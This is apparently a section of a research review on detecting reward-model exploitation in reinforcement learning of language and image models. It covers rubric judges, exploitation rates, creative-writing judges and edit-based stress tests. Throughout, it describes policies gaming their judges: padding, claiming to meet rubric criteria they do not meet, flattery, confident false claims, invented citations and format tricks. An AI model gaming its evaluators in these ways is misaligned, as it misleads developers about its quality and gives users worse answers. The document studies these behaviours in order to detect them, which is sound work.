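The team repeated the experiment with science prompts, using 368 test questions that were not in the training data. The reference score fell about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46%. On medical prompts it fell much less, by 3 points from its peak to its average over steps 400 to 600. Each result comes from a single run, but the scores of models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters also fell on both sets of prompts, so chance in one run is an unlikely explanation.

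The paper's proposed remedy, which gives it its name, is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no criterion earns a reward every time. The most useful result for detection is that training scores differed little between runs with and without the remedy. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Score on training prompts | Reference score on test prompts |
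|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 98.0% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 97.6% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 94.8% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 95.7% | 57.4% |

On the science prompts, the two policies differ by 7 points on the reference and by less than 1 point on the training score. A developer who saw only the training score would have had almost no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

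### Can a biased reference bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues don't claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores are ground truth in medicine, but they argue that their conclusion holds despite the judge's errors. A fixed bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down, but it couldn't make that curve fall while the training score rises. So they rely only on the divergence of the curves and draw no conclusion from the size of the gap.

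The argument is valid if "fixed" means that the bias is the same for every answer. In terms of the earlier formula, and leaving out noise, the change in the reference score between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta\,\text{reference} = \Delta\,\text{quality} + \Delta\,\text{average bias}$$

and the last term is zero only if the average bias stays the same as the policy changes. A judge can apply one unchanging rule and still fail this condition. Suppose the reference takes 10 points off any answer that contains a long bulleted list, whether or not the list is useful. If the share of answers with such lists grows from 10% to 60% during training, the average reference score falls by 5 points without any change in quality.

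The assumption that the reference judge's bias stays constant also needs an argument. Exploitation happens because the training judge's average bias grows as the policy changes, and the reference judge's bias might change too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims hold for a constant bias but not for one that depends on the answers.

They support their interpretation by examining the answers and the criteria on which the two judges disagree. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science prompts reached the length limit. With answers like these, a reference judge's bias against lists is a poor explanation for a fall of 22 points, though it might explain a fall of 3.

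The problem is more serious for matters of taste, where the training and reference scores can diverge just because the reference judge dislikes a style that the chosen readers enjoy. The most direct check is to ask those readers to compare stories from the checkpoint where the reference score peaked with stories from the final checkpoint.

### Judges of creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the comparison to fiction. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, and it matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label more pairs of human-written stories, then trained two kinds of smaller judges on those pairs. "Answer-Only" judges learned to name the better story immediately, while "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were rewarded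 for reaching the right verdict.

The team then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Every 10 steps, the team saved new stories, and both the training judge and the reference compared them. The team converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, a form of the Bradley-Terry model in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

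The Thinking judges agreed with the reference more often on the fixed test pairs at every size, but policies trained with the Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak reference rating in seven of eight matched pairs of runs. Their average advantage was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Similarly, an earlier version of one Thinking judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

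Accuracy on fixed pairs is an average over stories that people wrote, but a policy in training writes new stories, and training pushes it toward those the judge overrates. Two judges that make the same number of errors can therefore affect training very differently, depending on whether the policy can learn to write the stories they get wrong. LitBench's own reward model also did much worse on new AI stories than on Reddit stories.

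One run with a Thinking judge shows the curves parting clearly. The policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters.

| | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied chance that the later policy's story wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's rating | 1808 | 1972 | 72% |
| Reference rating | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The ratings come from separate scales, so subtracting 803 from 1808 would be meaningless, but the chances of winning they imply are comparable and point in opposite directions. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the reference rating was 577 only ten steps earlier, though 577 is also far below the peak.

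The timing of the peak matters for choosing a judge as well as a checkpoint. Training had raised this judge's accuracy from about 60% to about 83%, and the policy's reference rating peaked at 803, compared with 542 with the untrained judge. By step 460, however, the policy with the untrained judge was slightly ahead. A developer who looked only at the last checkpoint would have concluded that the more accurate judge had not helped.

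With Thinking judges of the same size, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, while the smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to when the gold score peaked, but they measured this by KL divergence rather than training step. It seems unsafe to assume that a larger policy will peak at the same step as a smaller one.

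Distance from the base model was a poor warning sign of reward-model exploitation in these experiments. When the team weakened the term that keeps the policy close to the base model, the peak reference rating rose from 357 to 1122, so a policy that has moved far from the base model may have improved a great deal.

The evidence that Answer-Only judges train better writers is weaker than the evidence that the training and reference scores diverged. The reference judge was also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may share preferences with the judges that did well. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger model compare the best checkpoints from two of the matched pairs, and it chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. But this comparison also provided no evidence that greater judge accuracy on the fixed pairs had produced better stories.

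A high reference rating also doesn't guarantee good fiction. In one of the Answer-Only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak checkpoint began with the same line. The judges compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so they could not notice repetition across prompts. Such undetected repetition is one way exploitation could raise a reference score too.

### When references disagree about pictures

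Image quality is also partly a matter of taste. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, to raise its score from HPSv2, a reward model fitted to human preferences between images. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the images degraded into garish, oversaturated colour.

The team also graded the trained model with five measures not used in its training. UniGenBench and GenEval check whether a picture contains what the description specifies. The other three rate the picture's general appeal or quality.

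| Measure | Before training | After training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |

A developer who had used any of the last three as the reference would have seen both scores rise and concluded that the model had improved. These scorers were separate from HPSv2, but they can reward the same vivid colours. The first two measures fell, but they are weak indicators of whether a picture is attractive.

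Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested such scorers more directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPS gave the image without the defect the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. An aesthetic score did so in 42% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scorers, in 68%, with ties counted as half. None of these scorers would be a dependable reference for a policy that had started to produce such defects.

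People can settle such disagreements. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues found that training a newer FLUX model on a preference score alone again raised the score while quality levelled off and then fell. They added rubric checks and withheld the preference reward from pictures with known exploits, such as unrequested patches of garbled text. In blind votes by Arena users, the resulting model rated 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

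## Separating judging errors from an incomplete standard

A training score based on a rubric can rise faster than a reference score for two reasons. The training judge may give credit for criteria that the answers don't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A more accurate judge would fix the first problem but not the second, so a developer needs to know which problem a run has.

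Mahmoud and colleagues test separately for false credits and for omissions from the rubric. To find false credits, they have stronger judges grade the same answers against the same rubric, so any difference in score comes from the judging. To find omissions, they have the stronger judges compare answers without seeing the rubric, which shows whether the judges still prefer the trained policy's answers.

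### Two training judges and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, in four runs. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run had a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

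On the base model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In science, it gave credit that the panel denied on 20% of criteria, an error that a policy can exploit, and denied credit that the panel gave on only 4%.

The panel can make mistakes too, so the team also compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per domain. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one about 75. Judged by the experts' labels, the panel members were about as accurate as the strong judge they were checking. The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, so the panel may be less reliable on answers from policies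 trained to score well with a judge.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The training judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
2. The developer keeps the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint.
3. All three panel members mark those criteria on the same answers.
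4. The developer divides the weight of the criteria that the whole panel rejects by the weight of all the newly credited criteria.

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Counting only new credits focuses the calculation on what the policy has just learned and excludes errors the judge was already making on the base model's outputs.

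Here is an invented rubric for a story about a lighthouse keeper, with ten criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays under 1,000 words | 2 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Takes place in one night | 3 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Describes the sea vividly | 3 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Has a comic moment | 2 | Met | Not met | 1 |
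| Gives the keeper a clear motive | 6 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Prepares the ending in the opening | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Makes the two speakers sound different | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Explains who sent the letter | 2 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Ends with a surprise | 5 | Not met | Met | 2 |
| Reveals the keeper's age indirectly | 4 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The training judge newly credits five criteria at step 125, with a total weight of 20. The whole panel rejects two of them, the prepared ending and the letter, which together weigh 6. The exploitation rate is therefore 6/20, or 30%. The panel also rejects the description of the sea, but this doesn't count toward the rate because the training judge had already credited it at step 100.

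If a majority of the panel were enough to reject a criterion, the different-sounding speakers would count too, and the rate would be 9/20, or 45%. Under the unanimity rule, the training judge's credit stands whenever at least one panel member agrees with it, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on the true rate of wrong credits. The bound depends on the panel rarely rejecting a criterion that an answer meets. If all three models are too strict in the same way, the measured rate can be too high.

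### Results under weak and strong judges

| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most new credits in the weak-judge runs were therefore wrong by the end of training, but the policy had still improved. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 25% for the base model to 38% at step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450. A high exploitation rate describes only the latest gains in the training score, so it doesn't mean the policy is worse than when it started.

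The rate can also rise without any increase in wrong credits. Suppose that early in training the new credits are 61 points of real improvement and 39 points of error. If the real improvement in a later window shrinks to 21 points and the errors stay at 39, the rate rises from 39% to 65%, so it helps to plot the weight of wrong credits alongside the rate. In these runs the number of errors seems to have increased too, since Mahmoud and colleagues describe later training as producing more of the same mistakes.

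They trained each setting only once, so a difference of a few points between runs could be chance. The large rise under the weak judge is less likely to be chance, because it also appeared when they trained policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts. There, the rate again started near 39% and climbed about 25 points.

Yang and colleagues used a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. Late in training, this share was about 40% on medical prompts and 37% on science prompts for their largest policy. The opposite error never exceeded 3.1% in their breakdown of the answers at step 600. Their measure isn't comparable with exploitation rates because it includes old errors as well as new ones. It still supports the finding that a weak judge's mistakes mostly favour the policy.

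### Three kinds of judging error

To find out why the judges gave credit wrongly, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

| Error | Share of cases | Invented example |
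|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | A letter should apologise and offer to repair the damage, but it only apologises |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | A letter should explain why the writer missed the funeral, but it only expresses regret |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | A wedding speech should joke about the groom's cooking, but it only mentions dinner |

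The grading instructions required the judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so the compound errors are failures to follow an explicit rule. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was similar for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric checking rather than quirks of one model. However, language models wrote and sorted all the explanations, which may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

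Some policies learn to invite such errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that increasingly claim to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation is missing. The study regrades these answers, instructing the judge not to reward the claim alone and to quote the text that supports each criterion about content. This check is also easy to apply to many creative tasks, since a judge that credits a piece for including an apology should be able to quote it. It works less well for qualities such as pace, which no single line demonstrates.

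A rubric's wording can contribute to judging errors. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that ambiguous criteria make the judge's scores noisy, and that criteria tied to surface wording reward phrasing over intent. Splitting "apologises and offers to repair the damage" into two criteria would make it harder for the judge to miss the second half. But it would also give half the credit to an apology with no offer of repair, which may be worthless to the person receiving it. The paper therefore recommends making each criterion the smallest *meaningful* unit rather than the smallest possible one.

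### Judging without the rubric

In the strong-judge medical run, the panel compared the final policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models judged the same answers both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

The judges working without a rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

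| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in almost every other respect. A strong training judge reduced the damage in both domains but did not prevent it. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

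"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name, because the judges were still told what to value. Their prompt defined the qualities in the table and instructed them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medicine, but it favours short, careful answers, and the comparison partly measures the difference between this standard and the rubric.

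The wording of such a prompt can greatly change the result. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained several medical policies with different rewards and compared each with the base model. One policy won 21% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and 89% under a prompt from an earlier paper. A policy trained on the ordinary rubric score won only 3% under the first prompt, but the paper doesn't report its result under the second.

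Another replication suggests that the medical reversal doesn't depend entirely on one prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy three times from different random seeds and used its own prompt for comparing answers without a rubric. Two judges from different companies preferred the base model's medical answers, one in 66% of decided comparisons and the other in 94%.

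### Do rubrics reward adding too much?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in what rubrics tend to ask for. Some criteria reward including something, such as a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while others reward avoiding a fault, such as a false statement. The first kind is easier to write, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead or bore the reader.

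The team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%; the rest was unclassified. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of presence criteria to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

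This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, checkpoints that satisfied more presence criteria also produced longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But many things change together during training, so these would correlate even if the weighting of the rubric caused none of them. The share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no relationship with presence criteria, so the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Testing the cause directly requires changing the reward and training again.

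Ryu and colleagues did this with medical prompts. They increased the weight of absence criteria in one run and added two general criteria, necessity and factual correctness, in another. They also designed a new reward that combines coverage of the rubric with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

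An answer that covers 80% of the rubric, but has only 20% of its sentences both necessary and correct, scores 0.32. An answer with 60% on both measures scores 0.60, so padding no longer raises the score. The method judges necessity by dividing the credit for each criterion among all the sentences that address it, so repetitive sentences each get little credit.

| Training reward | Wins against the base model | Average length (characters) |
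|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Increasing the weight of the existing absence criteria barely helped, so the 90% figure is probably not the whole explanation. Penalising the policy for unnecessary material helped a lot, but part of that improvement may be circular, because the precision reward and the judges' prompt both favour concise, accurate answers.

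*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation, which is that summing scores for separate criteria lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision with easy points elsewhere. The study scored medical answers on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The base model scored 54.1, and training on the ordinary sum reduced this to 26.0. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with other reweighting, left the score at 25.3. Asking the judge to read the same checklist and give one overall score raised it to 36.7.

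That recovers less than 40% of the loss, so the method of adding up the criteria is at most part of the cause. Keeping the ordinary sum but adding a criterion for staying in scope and suiting the person asking raised the score to 34.2. This suggests that the omissions matter too, although the new criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria measured. The experiments support the idea that these rewards give credit for extra material without penalizing it, but they don't show that the balance of presence and absence criteria is the main reason.

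### Applying the tests to taste

The reversal may not carry over to creative work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing prompts, and its two judges compared the policies' answers with the base model's without using a rubric. The table leaves out ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model |
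|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. The rubrics may have captured most of what makes such writing good, or the judges may favor the same fuller, more elaborate prose that the rubrics reward. No human readers took part in these comparisons, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

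In the science results, the two judges reached opposite conclusions even though they had the same instructions and read the same answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently considered the completeness worth the extra length. The judges had different priorities, and neither necessarily misread anything.

A rubric-free comparison can show that rubric scores conflict with overall judgements, but not which is right about a story. In medicine, a developer can support the overall judgement by checking the claims in the answers. For fiction or humour, only the chosen readers can decide which is right. If they prefer the base model's stories without seeing the rubric, even though a strong panel agrees that the trained policy's stories meet more criteria, the rubric omits or underweights something they care about. Their reasons can suggest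 what to add.

The exploitation rate also needs more care in these domains. If the training judge finds that two speakers sound different and the panel disagrees, the training judge may just be more easily satisfied, as some readers would be. A developer can calculate the rate separately for criteria that anyone could check and criteria that require taste, and use the readers' verdicts instead of the panel's for the criteria that require taste.

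## Changing a text to see what the score responds to

If a policy's scores rise as it adopts a new habit, such as breaking stories into one-line paragraphs, the developer can edit the habit out of a text and score it again. A lower score shows that the reward model was responding to something the edit removed. The developer then asks the chosen readers to compare the two versions, because the edit may also have made the writing worse.

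| Score after removing the feature | Readers' choice | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | No preference | The reward model overrates the feature |
| Falls | Prefer the edited text | The reward model rewards something that harms the writing |
| Falls | Prefer the original | The feature helps, though the score may exaggerate how much |
| Unchanged | Prefer the original | The reward model misses something readers value |

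Comparing unedited texts with and without the habit is cheaper, but such texts usually differ in other ways too.

This comparison should be blind too, and the readers shouldn't know that a language model did the editing. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes studies in which people rated identical articles as less meaningful, competent and trustworthy when they were labelled as machine-written.

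### Looking for weaknesses before training

Before training, a developer can use edits to find what a judge overrates. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, did this with OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain who sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as body parts, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

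The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. They also gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The article gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and later models may behave differently.

It also reports no human ratings of the same texts. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from AI judges. A developer can easily check this with a graded series by having readers rate every version and plotting their ratings beside the judge's. Readers may well enjoy a little noir atmosphere, so the judge's weakness begins where their ratings start to fall and its scores keep rising.

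Test phrases can also become less useful once they are published. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", which suggested that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. A developer who reuses published examples may therefore find no weakness in a judge that still overrates new nonsense of the same kind.

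Other edits suggest that vocabulary has little effect on such judges' scores. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged literary texts in different ways and had language models rate the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by 0.41 points (with an uncertainty of 0.46), compared with 2.3 points for damaging the voice and 2.8 for damaging the structure. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Heilig's result, since removing unusual words from a good text is a different edit from adding them to a plain one. Moëll also found that the models' stated reasons did not always match how they scored, so editing the text is a more reliable way to find out what affects a score than asking the judge.

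These tests all depend on someone suspecting a feature in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid this with REFORM, a method for finding answers that are clearly bad but score well, or clearly good but score badly. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a policy on preference data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so that it tends to write bad answers. As it writes, they steer it towards words that raise the reward model's score, while keeping the text fluent. To find good answers with low scores, they steer a normally trained policy towards words that lower the score.

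Tests of REFORM used two datasets about harmful and harmless answers, with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checking that the answers really were good or bad. REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores than random changes or asking a model to alter listed attributes. The simpler methods also found bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy can exploit, so REFORM's advantage is less clear for detecting exploitation than it is overall.

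Retraining the reward models with about 10% more data, built from these failures, made them less sensitive on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them, so a developer would still need to edit the examples to learn which feature raised the score. It is also harder to apply to matters of taste. Models' judgments usually agree when an answer is harmful, but a high-scoring joke from a policy trained to be unfunny may actually be funny, in which case the reward model hasn't failed.

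A weakness found before training matters only if the policy learns to use it. A policy that starts out writing ordinary stories might never produce enough of Heilig's kind of nonsense for training to reinforce it.

### Testing whether a gain survives

After training, the developer can edit the policy's outputs and score them again. The base model's outputs need the same edit, since a clumsy edit lowers the score of almost any text. Suppose the base model's stories score 6.0 and the trained policy's score 7.8. After an editor merges the one-line paragraphs in both sets, the stories score 5.9 and 6.4. The gain shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5, so about 70% of it depended on something the edit changed.

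Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) built a detector around a similar idea in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They trained language models on four tasks: summarising posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B served as judges. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs, 300 per task, and agreed closely (kappa of at least 0.78).

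The Evaluator Stress Test, as they call it, makes two kinds of edit to each output:

- Format edits turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or change other markup, while keeping the length within 5%.
- Content edits paraphrase the text or extract its key information, while keeping the format.

The test uses five edits of each kind and averages their scores. Automatic checks discard edits that change the meaning. One model converts the original and edited texts into vectors, which must have a similarity above 0.85. Another model must assign a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. Summaries must also keep most of the important names. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed, and human checkers considered about 87% of a sample equivalent to the originals. The false-alarm rate was 6.2% for edits that passed the checks and 18.3% for edits that failed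 them.

The test then calculates how much of the score's sensitivity comes from format:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the original's score minus the average score of the edited versions, so it is positive when editing lowers the score. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The team says $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and flags outputs above 0.6, a threshold they chose using separate labelled examples.

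### Problems with the ratio

Akter and colleagues give two example outputs with nearly equal scores from the judge. They don't report $G$ for them, but it follows from the formula:

| | Format exploitation | Legitimate improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Human score | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| $G$ | 1.63 | 0.35 |

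The test classifies both correctly, but 1.63 is outside the stated range. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 only if neither kind of edit raises the score, and here the content edits raised it by 0.12. If they had raised it by 0.30, $G$ would be 31. If they had raised it by just 0.02 more, $G$ would be −31 and the test would not flag the output.

Replacing negative values with zero would give the exploiting output a $G$ of 1.0, and using absolute values would give 0.72. Both are above the threshold, but the two repairs could put other outputs on different sides of it. It seems safer to report the format and content changes separately. This also avoids flagging trivial effects, since a format change of 0.01 with no content change gives a $G$ of nearly 1.

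The paper also proves that a high $G$ implies a minimum gap between the judge's score and true quality. At the 0.6 threshold, this minimum is 1.5 times $\Delta_{\text{content}}$, minus an allowance for faulty edits. For the exploiting output that illustrates the theorem, the minimum is −0.18 before the allowance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge overrates it.

The direction of the format effect is also unclear. In a summarising experiment, Akter and colleagues report that format edits such as adding headings and bullet points increased scores by an average of 0.23, while paraphrasing decreased them by 0.08. By their definition, $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ is −0.23 and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is +0.08. They may instead have meant that the original formatting was worth 0.23 points, which would reverse both signs. The ratio $G$ is 1.53 either way, so it can't be used to tell which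 reading is correct.

If the score falls when an editor removes bullet points, they were raising the output's score. A rise when an editor adds bullet points shows that the judge rewards them and that this output could have gained more from them. This second result reveals a weakness in the judge but doesn't show that the policy exploited it.

Paraphrasing is also a doubtful test of content. Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when the quality of the content changes, but their checks require a paraphrase to keep the meaning. A judge that scored only the content should give a faithful paraphrase the same score, so $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ would be about zero, and even a slight format effect would push $G$ close to 1. Stricter checks make this problem worse because the paraphrases that pass them stay closer to the original meaning.

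A better test would be to damage the content on purpose. An editor could remove the reason behind the main recommendation in a letter of advice, or delete the scene that prepares the ending of a story. Readers should confirm that the damaged version is worse, and a judge that responds to content should give it a lower score. Extracting the key information is closer to this test than paraphrasing is, but an extract that omits much should fail the check that the original and the extract imply each other.

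### How well the stress test works

Akter and colleagues report that people judged 74.2% of the flagged outputs to be exploitation (precision), and that the detector flagged 78.6% of the outputs people judged to be exploitation (recall). People found exploitation in about 205 of the 1,200 cases (17.1%). At these rates, the detector would catch about 161 of them and raise about 56 false alarms. If exploitation were rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

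The headline figures are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, but elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for all tasks together. Both sets of figures are for three detectors combined. One uses the edits, one tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and one looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Removing the edit test lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the other two detectors achieved most of the result without it.

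The edit test is much weaker when the exploit isn't a matter of format. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples each of three other exploits and measured how many each detector caught:

| Exploit | Edit test | Correlation tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

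Turning a flattering paragraph into a list hardly changes the score, because the flattery is still there. A developer who suspects flattery has to edit the flattery itself. Correlation tracking detects such exploits better, but it needs human scores to compare with the judge's.

Some evidence suggests that the flags are useful despite the problems with $G$. When the team used them to trigger changes in training, such as a 20% penalty on the scores of flagged outputs, the trained model's win rate with human raters was 60.4%, compared with 52.1% without the changes and 54.2% with extra computation but no detector. However, all four tasks are largely about information, and none involves fiction or humour.

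### Edits that change too much

Language models rarely change only what the instructions ask for. A model asked to make a story less sentimental may also correct its spelling, shorten its sentences and remove a joke, and any of these can affect the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

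$$\text{effect} = R(\text{removed, then restored}) - R(\text{removed})$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score. For texts that lack the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The rewriting model produces both versions, so the unintended changes it tends to make should cancel out when the developer averages over many texts.

The team tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with one. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6.

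With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is a drop of 2.0 points (−7.6 minus −5.6). With a double rewrite, the estimated effect is zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the team added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time and found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of unedited long and short answers suggested. They concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. That conclusion depends on how the rewriting model lengthens an answer, though, and a policy in training may learn a kind of padding that the rewriting model never produces.

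The side effects are sure to cancel if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Creative edits can easily break the first assumption. A model will probably write more when asked for lyrical prose and less when asked for plain prose, so the comparison would mix the effect of lyricism with the effect of length.

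Careful instructions can reduce this problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of rewrites to study how preference models respond to jargon and vagueness. One instruction produces a vague answer that touches on many topics, and the next asks for a more precise answer of about the same length that covers one topic in depth.

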